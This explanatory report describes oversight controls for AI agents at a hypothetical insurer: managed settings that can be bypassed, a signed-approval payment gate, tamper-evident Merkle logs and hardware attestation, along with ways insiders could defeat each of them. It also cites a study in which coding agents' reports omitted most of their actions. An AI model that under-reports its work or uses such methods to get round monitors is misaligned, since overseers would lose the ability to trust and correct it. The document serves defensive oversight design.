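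Whether a control should fail open or closed depends on what could happen while it is down. If the insurer's coding agents work only on test copies of the software, failing open for an hour does little harm, while failing closed could stop every developer from working. The insurer should make the control on payments above 5,000 euros fail closed, with a manual procedure for urgent cases. But if a control that fails closed breaks down every week, staff will look for another tool.

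### "Not a security boundary"

Anthropic describes its server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". "Client-side" means the program on the employee's machine enforces the settings, so their strength depends on who controls that machine. On a laptop the company does not manage, an employee can bypass the settings without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends device management for stronger enforcement, because the operating system can then stop the user from editing the policy. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can still edit it, but device-management software can restore the approved version on a schedule.

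Other providers make similar admissions. Codex signs its saved copy of the requirements to detect changes to the file. According to a developer's note in OpenAI's code, *cloud-requirements* (2026), this prevents "unsophisticated tampering", but "determined circumvention is outside of our threat model", the set of attacks the design should withstand. Google's guidance for its coding agent Gemini CLI, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, warns companies not to treat such settings as "a foolproof security boundary". Gemini CLI's *Enterprise Admin Controls* recommends separate controls that users cannot override locally.

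Managed settings are still worth having because they work well against users in a hurry, who would choose bypass mode if the menu offered it but won't spend an afternoon defeating a policy. They also make circumvention easier to recognise, since a developer who has worked around a managed rule can't easily claim that there was no rule. But they give the insurer little protection against a determined developer, and none against the administrator who writes the policy. Any Owner of the insurer's Claude account can change the settings for everyone. Anthropic's audit log records the account, the device and the old and new values, which helps an investigator afterwards but does not prevent the change.

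### Where the check runs

The insurer could enforce its rule on payments above 5,000 euros in at least three places. One is an agent's settings on a laptop, but there the rule applies only to one program on one machine, and the person it is meant to restrain may control that machine.

The second place is a gateway, a server that the agent's traffic has to pass through. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026) announced a gateway that a company runs itself, between its developers' copies of Claude Code and the model. The gateway holds the credential for the company's account with the model provider. Anthropic says each developer holds only a credential for the gateway, so the company can decide on its own server who may use which model. A copy of Claude Code exits if it cannot reach the gateway at startup, but it still keeps running if an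 hourly update fails.

However, this gateway would not stop a payment, because it sits between the agent and the model, and payments go from the agent to the payment system. To control payments, the insurer needs a check on that second path.

The payment system is the strongest place to enforce a payment limit. If it rejects every unapproved payment above 5,000 euros, the limit holds whether the request came from the approved agent, a different agent or a script written by a developer. But the payment system has little more than the amount and the bank account, so it cannot check whether the policy covers the damage or whether anyone has examined the claim.

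### A gate that requires signed approvals

One way to supply the missing information is to require the agent to submit evidence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a gate modelled on how institutions control doctors and financial officers. For example, a prescription for a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for drug interactions, but the pharmacist does not supervise the doctor's reasoning. Under the proposal, the agent plans freely but has no power to carry out designated high-risk actions.

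The gate relies on digital signatures. Each source of evidence has a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and the gate has the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. At the insurer, a payment of 9,000 euros for water damage might go through these steps:

1. The agent tells the gate which payment it wants to make. The gate issues a random identifier for that payment and lists the evidence it needs.
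2. The agent collects three signed statements. The policy database confirms that the customer had cover on the day of the damage, the loss adjuster's system confirms the amount, and an approver outside the claims department agrees to the payment. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The gate checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and makes sure that no statement is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the contents, and refuses the payment unless the rule permits it.
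4. The gate makes the payment and logs the decision with its evidence.

The agent cannot forge a statement because it does not have the private keys. It cannot reuse an approval from another claim because the identifier would not match. The insurer could also require a signed statement of the total already paid on the claim, which would expose split payments.

This means that whoever runs the agent cannot change the payment limit. Even if a developer rewrote the agent's instructions, deleted the approval step from its harness and replaced the model, the agent could not pay 9,000 euros on its own.

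Salfeld-Nebgen lists several limits. The gate can confirm that a source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true, so a false entry in the policy database still gets a genuine signature. Statements expire because a fact can change between the signature and the payment. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through individually legitimate steps. The paper presents a proof of concept with worked examples from software deployment and prescribing, and does not measure how the gate performs in a working organisation.

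A limit that matters more for policyholders is that the gate covers only the actions the organisation designates. An insurer has an obvious reason to designate payments, but a wrongful refusal involves no payment and would never reach the gate. To protect policyholders, the insurer would also have to designate sending a refusal as a high-risk action, even though the check might cost it money.

### Separation of duties

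Anyone who can edit the gate's rule or register a new public key can defeat the gate, so the insurer has to divide that power. Separation of duties can mean that two people approve each change, that administrators do not use the system they administer, or that the deployment system accepts only reviewed code. Combining all three is stronger, because a second approver achieves little if the first person can install the change directly.

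Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check in Borg, the system that runs the company's services. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most source code. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate of what went into it. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks that the program meets the service's policy before giving it the credentials it needs to reach other services and their data.

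By default, settings go through the same review as code, so an engineer cannot change a parameter at the last moment. Changes to a service's policy also need review. Borg checks for this review even if the engineer is otherwise authorised to deploy the program, which would help in a case like Amazon's. It also makes review a condition of running the software, which xAI's process for Grok's instructions apparently did not.

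The insurer could handle its payment limit the same way. A developer proposes a new figure, someone outside the developer's team approves it, and the deployment system installs only approved figures. Neither person can edit the live server. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) recommends a similar division for Google's cloud customers, with separate projects for the policy, the list of approving authorities and the approvals themselves.

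Google allows looser policies for services without access to sensitive data, and in rare cases a service with an approved exception can turn the check off entirely. A growing list of exceptions would be drift, so someone has to review the list as well as each request. Lees and Chuvakin also report that Google began by only monitoring violations, and found that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually enforces the policy almost from the start. These are Google's own accounts, and they do not include the number of improper changes the system has stopped.

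### Emergency overrides

Strict controls need an authorised emergency override, or staff will find their own way round them during the first serious outage. At Google, a developer can run unreviewed code by setting an emergency flag and giving a justification. The system logs the justification with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, a separate process checks for programs that break the current policy, including those started under an emergency flag, and alerts their owners.

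Google describes alerts but no automatic expiry. The insurer should add one, because otherwise a three-day override after a storm can stay in force for months. The insurer could use the same signed statements as for the payment gate. Two managers, one of them from outside the claims department, sign a statement that raises the limit to 15,000 euros for storm claims and expires after 72 hours. The gate then returns to the normal limit automatically, and an extension needs two new signatures.

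Someone who did not request the override should review the payments made under it. The reviewer should also count the overrides, because an override every week would suggest a gap in the normal arrangements, such as the missing weekend approver.

### Laboratories that switched off their audit trails

Drug testing shows what can happen when the people who produce a record also administer the system that keeps it. Laboratories test medicines with instruments such as chromatographs, which separate a sample into its components. The instruments' software can keep an audit trail, which automatically records who ran each test and when, and what they later changed or deleted. An analyst under pressure to release a batch may not want that record kept.

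FDA's *Adamson Analytical Laboratories, Inc* (2021), a warning letter from the US drug regulator, describes a contract laboratory in California. Analysts had administrator rights on some instruments' software, so they could delete test data and switch audit trails on and off. Instruments had run without an active audit trail from at least April 2018 until February 2021, a few weeks before the inspection. FDA had cited a similar violation in 2016. The laboratory promised to remove the analysts' administrator rights, but its own documents showed that they still had improper rights. In the letter, FDA does not accuse anyone of falsifying a result, but without audit trails an inspector would have struggled to rule it out.

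In 2019, an inspector at an Indian laboratory found that staff had switched on the audit trail only a few days earlier, according to *Audit Trail in the Centre of an FDA Warning Letter*. An inspector who looked only at the current setting would have found nothing wrong.

FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) describes a drug manufacturer in Illinois where analysts shared a username and password and could change and delete data. Inspectors found deleted test files in the computer's recycle bin. They also found that an analyst had run "trial" tests with out-of-specification results, repeated the test, and reported only the passing result. The company blamed an employee for the deletions and a software update for letting users bypass access restrictions. But its written procedure had called for trial tests and told staff not to treat them as raw data. Taking away the analysts' administrator rights would have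 protected the files but would not have corrected that procedure.

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) recommends giving the administrator role, including any right to alter files and settings, to people "independent from those responsible for the record content". It also recommends that laboratories use technical means, where possible, to restrict who can change settings, and keep a list of who has access to what. Under the guidance, shared accounts are unacceptable for changing data because nobody can tell who made the change, and the people who review a test record should also review its audit trail.

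Warning letters cover only laboratories where inspectors found serious problems, so they cannot show how common the practice is. But FDA found analysts with administrator rights in 2021 and again in 2025, years after the guidance appeared, so published advice was not enough to end the practice. For the insurer, the guidance implies that neither the claims department nor the developers of its agent should administer the agent's log.

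### Collusion, pressure and delay

Separation of duties fails if the people involved collude. Suppose that one employee in fifty would knowingly approve an improper change. If the insurer assigns approvers at random, a dishonest developer has a 2 percent chance of getting one who agrees, and an approver who refuses will know about the attempt. If the developer chooses the approver, the chance could be close to 100 percent. Random assignment takes almost no extra work, though it helps less in a small team where everyone knows each other.

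It also offers little protection against pressure from above if every possible approver reports to the head of claims. An approver from internal audit can refuse more easily, as long as the head of claims has no say in their pay. FDA's guidance acknowledges that quality systems can break down without management's support.

Delay is the most routine drawback. If the insurer makes 200 payments a day above the limit and each approval takes four minutes, approvals take more than 13 hours a day, the work of nearly two full-time employees. If a storm raises the number to 1,000 a day, approvals would take about 67 hours a day. Salfeld-Nebgen considers the burden of collecting evidence proportionate for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones. The insurer should therefore reserve the full procedure for the few actions that could do serious harm, or approvers will start to approve requests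 without reading them.

### Tools and models outside the gate

A control applies only to work that passes through it. Anthropic says Claude Code's managed settings "bind Claude Code only", so they do not affect a developer who uses another tool. A check at the payment system still applies, whichever tool sent the request, but it does not cover staff use of shadow AI for work that involves no payment.

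Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. If the insurer runs such a model on its own machines, the provider cannot deliver settings, monitor requests, suspend the account or keep records. The provider can attach licence terms but has no technical means of enforcing them. The insurer can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

The insurer's internal controls work just as well with an open-weight model: its payment system can still require signed approvals, and its deployment system can still reject a model that nobody has reviewed. But these controls restrain employees on the organisation's behalf, so they protect outsiders only while the organisation wants them to work. An investigator who doubted the insurer could ask the provider of a hosted model for its records. If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no outside provider would hold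 those records, so the investigator would have to test how the agent behaves or get evidence from the machines that the insurer could not fake, such as a statement signed by the hardware.

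## Records that show when they have been altered

A developer with full rights to the insurer's server could raise the payment limit to 50,000 euros, let one large payment through, restore the limit and delete the log entry for the change. An investigator who checked the next day would find the approved configuration and a log that matched it.

The insurer could try to make its log tamper-resistant, so that the developer cannot delete the entry, or tamper-evident, so that the deletion shows. Tamper-evidence is often the realistic aim against someone with full administrator rights, because that person controls the machine running any program that blocks deletion. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it takes storage that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or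 a paper printout, and someone can still throw those away. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, accept that tamper-resistance may be impossible against insiders with high-level access, but argue that a log should still guarantee detection.

Detection also discourages some tampering. A log that reveals deleted entries makes staff who switch off a safeguard more likely to be caught, so they have less reason to do so, as long as somebody checks the log.

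### From one hash to a chain

A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who keeps only the hash of a log entry can therefore check later whether the entry has changed.

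A hash chain links log entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it. If a developer alters entry 6, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 7. Correcting entry 7 changes that entry's hash too, so the developer has to rewrite every later entry. If each hash were only stored next to its own entry, the developer could alter the entry and replace that one hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for AI agents, traces the technique of chaining hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

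A developer with full rights can alter an entry and rewrite the rest of the hash chain in moments. Schneier and Kelsey make this harder with a secret key that changes after every entry. A trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy of the first key. The logging machine uses the current key to authenticate an entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. Hash functions cannot be run backwards, so an intruder who takes over after entry 6 finds the key for entry 7 but cannot recover the earlier ones. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap when the two machines next communicate.

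This works against an intruder who arrives late, but the insurer's own administrator has been there from the start and could have copied the first key. In an email that Travis H. reproduces in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them. Crosby and Wallach's approach suits the insurer better because it treats whoever runs the log as untrustworthy from the beginning and relies on outside auditors who keep checking it.

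### A log with eight entries

Checking a long chain is slow, because an auditor has to go through every entry between two points. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Certificate Transparency uses such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. Its standard, set out by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, has two rules, in which *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data:

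- The hash of an entry *d* is *H*(0 ‖ *d*).
- The hash of a pair is *H*(1 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*).

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the example below gives each entry a made-up two-digit hash. It combines each pair by multiplying the left hash by 3 and the right by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. This rule would be easy to cheat, unlike SHA-256, but changes spread through the tree in the same way. In the last column, the developer has replaced entry 6 with "Developer restarts the server".

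| Entries covered | Content or calculation | Original hash | Hash after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent pays 1,200 euros on claim 101 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | Agent pays 4,800 euros on claim 102 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | Agent requests approval to pay 9,000 euros on claim 103 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | Approver agrees to the payment on claim 103 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | Agent pays 9,000 euros on claim 103 | 27 | 27 |
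| 6 | Developer raises the limit to 50,000 euros | 51 | **18** |
| 7 | Agent pays 30,000 euros on claim 104 | 93 | 93 |
| 8 | Agent pays 700 euros on claim 105 | 46 | 46 |
| 1–2 | 3 × 14 + 7 × 62 = 476 | 76 | 76 |
| 3–4 | 3 × 35 + 7 × 80 = 665 | 65 | 65 |
| 5–6 | 3 × 27 + 7 × 51 = 438 | 38 | **07** |
| 7–8 | 3 × 93 + 7 × 46 = 601 | 01 | 01 |
| 1–4 | 3 × 76 + 7 × 65 = 683 | 83 | 83 |
| 5–8 | 3 × 38 + 7 × 01 = 121 | 21 | **28** |
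| 1–8 | 3 × 83 + 7 × 21 = 396 | 96 | **45** |

Altering entry 6 changes four of the fifteen hashes: its own and the three above it. The top one is the root hash, which depends on every entry. Anyone who kept the original root hash, 96, can compare it with the new one and see that the log has changed.

### Signed tree heads and two kinds of proof

At regular intervals, the log's operator publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root hash, the number of entries and the time. The signature prevents the insurer from later denying that it published that root.

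An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the original entry 6 and a signed tree head with the root 96. The insurer supplies three hashes: 27 for entry 5, 01 for entries 7–8 and 83 for entries 1–4. The auditor hashes entry 6 to get 51, combines it with 27 to get 38, combines that with 01 to get 21, and combines 83 with 21 to get 96, which matches the signed root. The auditor doesn't need to read any other entry. With the altered entry 6, the same steps give 45, which doesn't match.

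Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries therefore needs a proof of about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a 3-kilobyte proof from their tree-based prototype, where a simple hash chain might require 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a claims department would produce.

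A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every entry in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the insurer published a tree head on Monday after six entries. The standard splits six entries into a group of four and a group of two, so Monday's root combines 83 with 38 to give 15. On Tuesday the log has eight entries and the root is 96. To link the two roots, the insurer supplies 83, 38 and 01. The auditor uses the first two to reproduce Monday's 15 and all three to reproduce Tuesday's 96.

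If the developer altered entry 6 on Monday night, the hash for entries 5–6 would change from 38 to 07. If the developer then supplied 07, the auditor would calculate Monday's root as 98, which doesn't match the signed root of 15 the auditor already holds. If the developer supplied the old 38, the auditor would get Monday's root but not the altered log's new root of 45. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

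### Witnesses and outside copies

The insurer can still rewrite a log that nobody else has seen. It can alter entry 6, recalculate the tree, sign a new tree head and throw the old one away. Every proof will then work. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, concedes that if a privileged user rewrites the system's whole log, the change can be detected only by checking the log against a hash stored elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator controls the append-only log.

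The tree heads therefore have to reach someone outside the insurer quickly. If the insurer sends one to its regulator each midnight, the developer who raised the limit at noon has twelve hours to rewrite the log before anyone outside holds a tree head that covers the change. Sending one every hour would cut that to at most an hour.

Even if the insurer sends tree heads out, it could keep two logs, showing its own auditors the real one and the regulator a version in which the limit never changed. Each version would be consistent with its own past, so each would pass every consistency proof. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their checks and conclude that users must treat the log as a trusted third party unless some other mechanism exposes the difference. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the tree heads they receive, or that the log's operator publish them where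 everyone sees the same ones. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots would prove that the insurer had signed two versions of the log.

A witness is an outside party that does this checking routinely. It keeps the last tree head it saw, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. The protection depends heavily on how many signatures auditors require. Suppose the insurer uses three witnesses. If auditors require all three signatures, the insurer has to corrupt all three witnesses to maintain two versions, but one witness's breakdown stops auditors from accepting new tree heads. If auditors require any two signatures, the insurer only has to corrupt one witness, which can sign both versions while the two honest witnesses each sign a different one.

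Witnesses need only the tree heads and proofs, so they learn nothing about individual claims. But they cannot restore a deleted entry from a 32-byte root, so the insurer also needs a copy of the entries somewhere its own administrators cannot reach. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can send each new entry to a trusted machine immediately.

### Standards and proposals for agent logs

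In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design for such logs, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) group wrote it mainly for records about software, such as security test results. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt later without contacting the service. In late 2026 the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed a companion document, on how programs communicate with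 such a service, as awaiting publication.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies this design to AI agents. The organisation that runs the agent signs a record of each important action, such as a payment or a credit decision, and an independent custodian keeps the log. The custodian rejects a record if its sequence number is wrong, if it does not link to the previous record or if it arrives more than 300 seconds after it was captured. Emirdag states that the guarantees are "void" if one party plays both roles. If the two parties collude, they can invent or suppress records, and someone who relies only on that custodian's receipts will not notice.

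Emirdag's proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it was due to expire in October 2026. It also has several competitors. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) compares at least five, including *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026). An insurer that buys a logging product now may therefore find that its regulator's tools cannot read the records. There is more agreement that audit records must be tamper-evident. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a draft on authorising agents, from another IETF working group, requires this.

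Records that reveal tampering are unlikely to be too slow or expensive to keep. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and posts the roots to a public blockchain. The recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and posting a root after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split version. This mainly confirms that the program works, since the mathematics already guarantees detection when the verifier has an authentic root.

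Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only where the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The insurer and its regulator could agree on a witness in advance, so they would not need a blockchain.

### Events that never reach the log

The main weakness of a tamper-evident log is that it doesn't reveal events nobody recorded, because its proofs cover only the entries in the log. Had the drug laboratories that switched off their audit trails used such a log, the Merkle tree of whatever they did record would still have been intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register some statements and withhold others.

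Sequence numbers reveal only some missing records. If the insurer deletes record 7 after numbering it, the jump from 6 to 8 reveals the deletion. Emirdag relies on such gaps as evidence of suppression even when someone has compromised the program that captures the records. But a compromised program could skip an action without numbering it, and the next action would then become number 7, leaving no gap.

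*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. In its design, every decision automatically produces a record that is "complete by construction", so developers do not have to remember to log it. But the design does not cover a developer who takes the payment system's password and runs a script outside the architecture.

To find omissions, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao recommends comparing the two in both directions. For the insurer's payments, the bank statement is such a record. Every transfer on it should have a log entry, and every logged payment should appear on it. Refusals don't appear on a bank statement, so an auditor could instead take the list of claims received and check that each one was paid, has a logged refusal, or is still open. To test whether that list is complete, the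 auditor could compare it with a sample of the letters that policyholders received.

The insurer could also make logging a condition of acting. The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers eventually to reject certificates that are not in a log, which would force issuers to log them. Similarly, the insurer's payment system could reject any payment above 5,000 euros that arrives without a receipt from the log, so that omitting the entry would block the payment. A refusal letter could also carry a receipt that the policyholder can have checked, but this works only if a refusal without a receipt has no effect.

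### False and uninformative entries

An authentic log entry can be false, like the signed statements at the payment gate. If a developer replaces the monitor with a program that passes everything, the log may contain a thousand authentic entries that record no problem.

An agent's own account of its work is an especially poor source. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with logs of what they did in 5,115 sessions. On average, the reports omitted 90.6 percent of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But an insurer that sealed such reports in a Merkle tree would be protecting summaries that already lacked most of the evidence. Entries in the record should come from the systems that carry out the actions.

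Entries also need enough detail for someone to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the log covers the action at all. The entry "Developer changed the payment limit" covers the action, but an investigator also needs the old value, the new value and the name of whoever approved it.

Approvals are harder, since even a valid one can't show what the approver understood. Zhao gives an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail server's log confirms delivery. But the firm's authorisation server, which issues the approvals that count, has no approval for that email. If the authorisation server's log is complete, the email disproves the firm's claim, but if the log for that hour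 is missing, nobody can tell whether the email broke the rule.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a bare list of actions cannot show whether a person was able to intervene. For that, the log must also record who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had to do it. The insurer could log when an approver opened a claim and when they approved it. Someone who approves a 9,000-euro claim two seconds after opening it has almost certainly not read the file, though a gap of five minutes does not prove that they have.

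### Entries that would reveal a changed configuration

The insurer needs more than a log of configuration changes, because a developer who bypasses the normal procedure may also bypass the log. Zhao points out that a configuration file shows what an agent could do, while only the record of a run shows what it did. The record of each claim decision should therefore identify the model, instructions, payment limit and monitor in force at the time. Proposals for agent logs include much of this. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the policy version and hashes of the agent's code with each action. Emirdag requires the model's name and version, and defines a separate record type for configuration changes.

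| Change at the insurer | Entry that would reveal it | How someone could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer raises the payment limit | The limit stored with each payment, or a payment of 30,000 euros with no approval | Store the old limit, and forge an approval |
| Administrator stops the monitor | Decisions without a monitor result | Substitute a program that passes everything |
| Developer swaps the model | The model version stored with each decision | Store the approved model's name |
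| Developer rewrites the instructions | A new hash of the instructions | Store the hash of the approved text |
| Administrator creates a false "second person" | The new account's first entry in the account system's log | Borrow a real colleague's login |

Entries about what happened are harder to falsify than entries about settings. In the eight-entry example, the developer disguised the change to the limit as a server restart, but entry 7 still records a 30,000-euro payment with no approval before it. To hide that, the developer would have to forge an approval from a named colleague, who could deny it, or leave the payment out of the log, which would then not match the bank statement. But if the insurer's server reports the hash of the approved instructions while sending the model different ones, the log can still look normal.

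Comparing the insurer's log with other organisations' records can expose some of these lies. For example, if the model runs on its provider's servers, the provider's usage records should show the same model as the log.

### The privacy of logged staff

A log detailed enough to expose the developer also covers everyone else. It shows when each claims handler starts and stops, how many cases they close and how long they look at each one. The two-second approval is useful evidence about a safeguard, but a manager could use the same timings to rank staff by speed, which would push approvers to read even less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to developers or auditors who do not need them. It calls for limits on what the records can be used for, who can see them and how long the organisation keeps them. Without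 such limits, some staff may well start using AI tools the organisation has not approved.

The usual solution is to keep the content out of the tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues store only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the permanent log. They encrypt the content with a separate key for each event and store it elsewhere. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys. However, anyone who obtains the master key for a batch, for instance by court order, can read everything in that batch.

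Hashes can also leak information. If an entry contains a plain hash of an employee number and the insurer has 500 employees, anyone can hash all 500 numbers and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as the random value stays secret. Timestamps and sequence numbers remain visible in any case, and Emirdag notes that these alone reveal how often an agent is active and when, so access to them needs restricting as well.

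An append-only log also conflicts with deleting personal data. *aiAuthZ* resolves this by clearing the encrypted content of old entries, keeping their hashes so the chain still passes its checks, and adding an entry for each erasure. But the insurer could use the same procedure to destroy inconvenient evidence and cite privacy as the reason. The log would show that someone erased the details of a refusal in March, but not what those details were. An independent custodian could guard against this by holding an encrypted copy for a fixed retention period that the insurer could not shorten alone.

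## Proving remotely which software is running

A developer who controls the insurer's server can make it log the hash of the approved instructions while the agent follows different ones. With attestation, the hardware reports what is running, instead of software that the developer can edit. The hardware hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key that nobody at the insurer can read. Someone elsewhere can then compare the signed hash with an approved value.

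The hardware usually provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or cloud machine that isolates a program from the rest of the system. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the program is isolated even from privileged software such as the operating system. An administrator with every password to the server can still shut the program down, but should not be able to read its memory or change its code while it runs.

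### From start-up to a signed report

Suppose the insurer runs the claims agent's harness, payment limit and monitor inside a TEE, and the regulator wants to check from its own office that they are the approved versions.

The process begins with measurement, which means hashing each piece of software so that someone can later check whether it matches an approved version. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the IETF's general design for attestation. In its example, a program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which could in turn measure an application. Each program measures the next one before starting it, because a program that measured itself could report a false hash.

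Many systems combine these measurements into one running value. The made-up hash from the log example shows how, with the old value on the left and the new measurement on the right. The value starts at 0, and the approved bootloader, operating system and claims program hash to 41, 27 and 63.

| Running value after measuring | Approved software | Altered claims program (hash 18) | Altered operating system (hash 35) |
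|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 3 × 0 + 7 × 41 = 287, so 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Operating system | 3 × 87 + 7 × 27 = 450, so 50 | 50 | 3 × 87 + 7 × 35 = 506, so **06** |
| Claims program | 3 × 50 + 7 × 63 = 591, so 91 | 3 × 50 + 7 × 18 = 276, so **76** | 3 × 06 + 7 × 63 = 459, so **59** |

Altering any program changes the final value. Software can add to the running value but cannot set it back, so an altered operating system cannot erase the evidence that it was altered.

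The chip signs the final value with a private key. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases even the device's owner must not be able to extract or modify this key. This is essential here because the insurer, the party under suspicion, may own the server. Either the manufacturer puts the key into the chip or the chip generates its own, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. Anyone who copied the private key at the factory could forge reports.

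According to Amazon Web Services, signed reports from its TEE, Nitro Enclaves, include the time and a certificate as well as the measurement. A program can add its own data, such as the hash of a decision it has just made. It can also add a public key, which lets the regulator encrypt a message that only the attested program can read.

A genuine report may be out of date. The insurer could save Monday's report, install altered software on Tuesday and send the old report to anyone who asked. To prevent this, the regulator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the chip includes the nonce in what it signs. Monday's report would contain the wrong number. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives: identifiers that a central service issues at intervals, and a trustworthy clock, though many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

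A nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the regulator sent the nonce. The measurement in the report may date from the last time the server started, which could be months earlier.

Finally, the regulator checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement matches an approved value. AWS's software displays the measurements when someone builds a program for an enclave. An outside laboratory can therefore work out the expected value in advance by building the same source code, provided the build always gives the same result.

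A verifier can easily neglect to compare reported measurements with approved values. AWS leaves outside services to write their own rules about which measurements to accept. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave started in debug mode reports measurements that are all zeros. A regulator whose software checked the signature but not the measurement would accept such a report.

### Who plays which part

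RFC 9334 divides the work among several roles. In this example, the insurer's regulator and an audit firm fill two of them, though other outsiders could.

| Role | What it does | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The server that runs the claims agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester measures and signs properly | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | A laboratory that has reviewed and built the software |
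| Verifier | Checks the evidence and signs a result | The audit firm |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The regulator, when it decides whether the agent may refuse claims |

The result can be worthless if one organisation plays several of these roles. If the insurer supplies the approved measurements itself, a match proves only that it is running the software it submitted, which could be a version with no monitor. If it also runs the verifier, a developer can alter the verifier without changing the attester.

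RFC 9334 describes two ways to have the insurer's evidence checked. In the passport model, the insurer sends its evidence to the audit firm, receives a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the insurer sends the evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to the audit firm. The passport model is less work when many parties want the same answer. But the insurer could keep showing a result after changing its software, so the result should expire quickly.

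Attestation can also restrain the insurer's own staff without involving an outsider. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank system that refuses to deal with any machine not known to be in a good state. The insurer's payment system could do the same. If a developer raised the limit in the attested software and restarted it, the measurement would change and the payment system would block the agent's payments. The developer must not be able to add the new measurement to the approved list, so changes to that list need the same separation of duties as the payment gate.

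### Proof that a guardrail ran

Users of an online agent usually have to trust the developer's claim that its safeguards are on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for cases where a developer might skip a declared guardrail or run an altered version. A guardrail here is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and can block them. The guardrail is public, but the developer can keep the agent's instructions secret.

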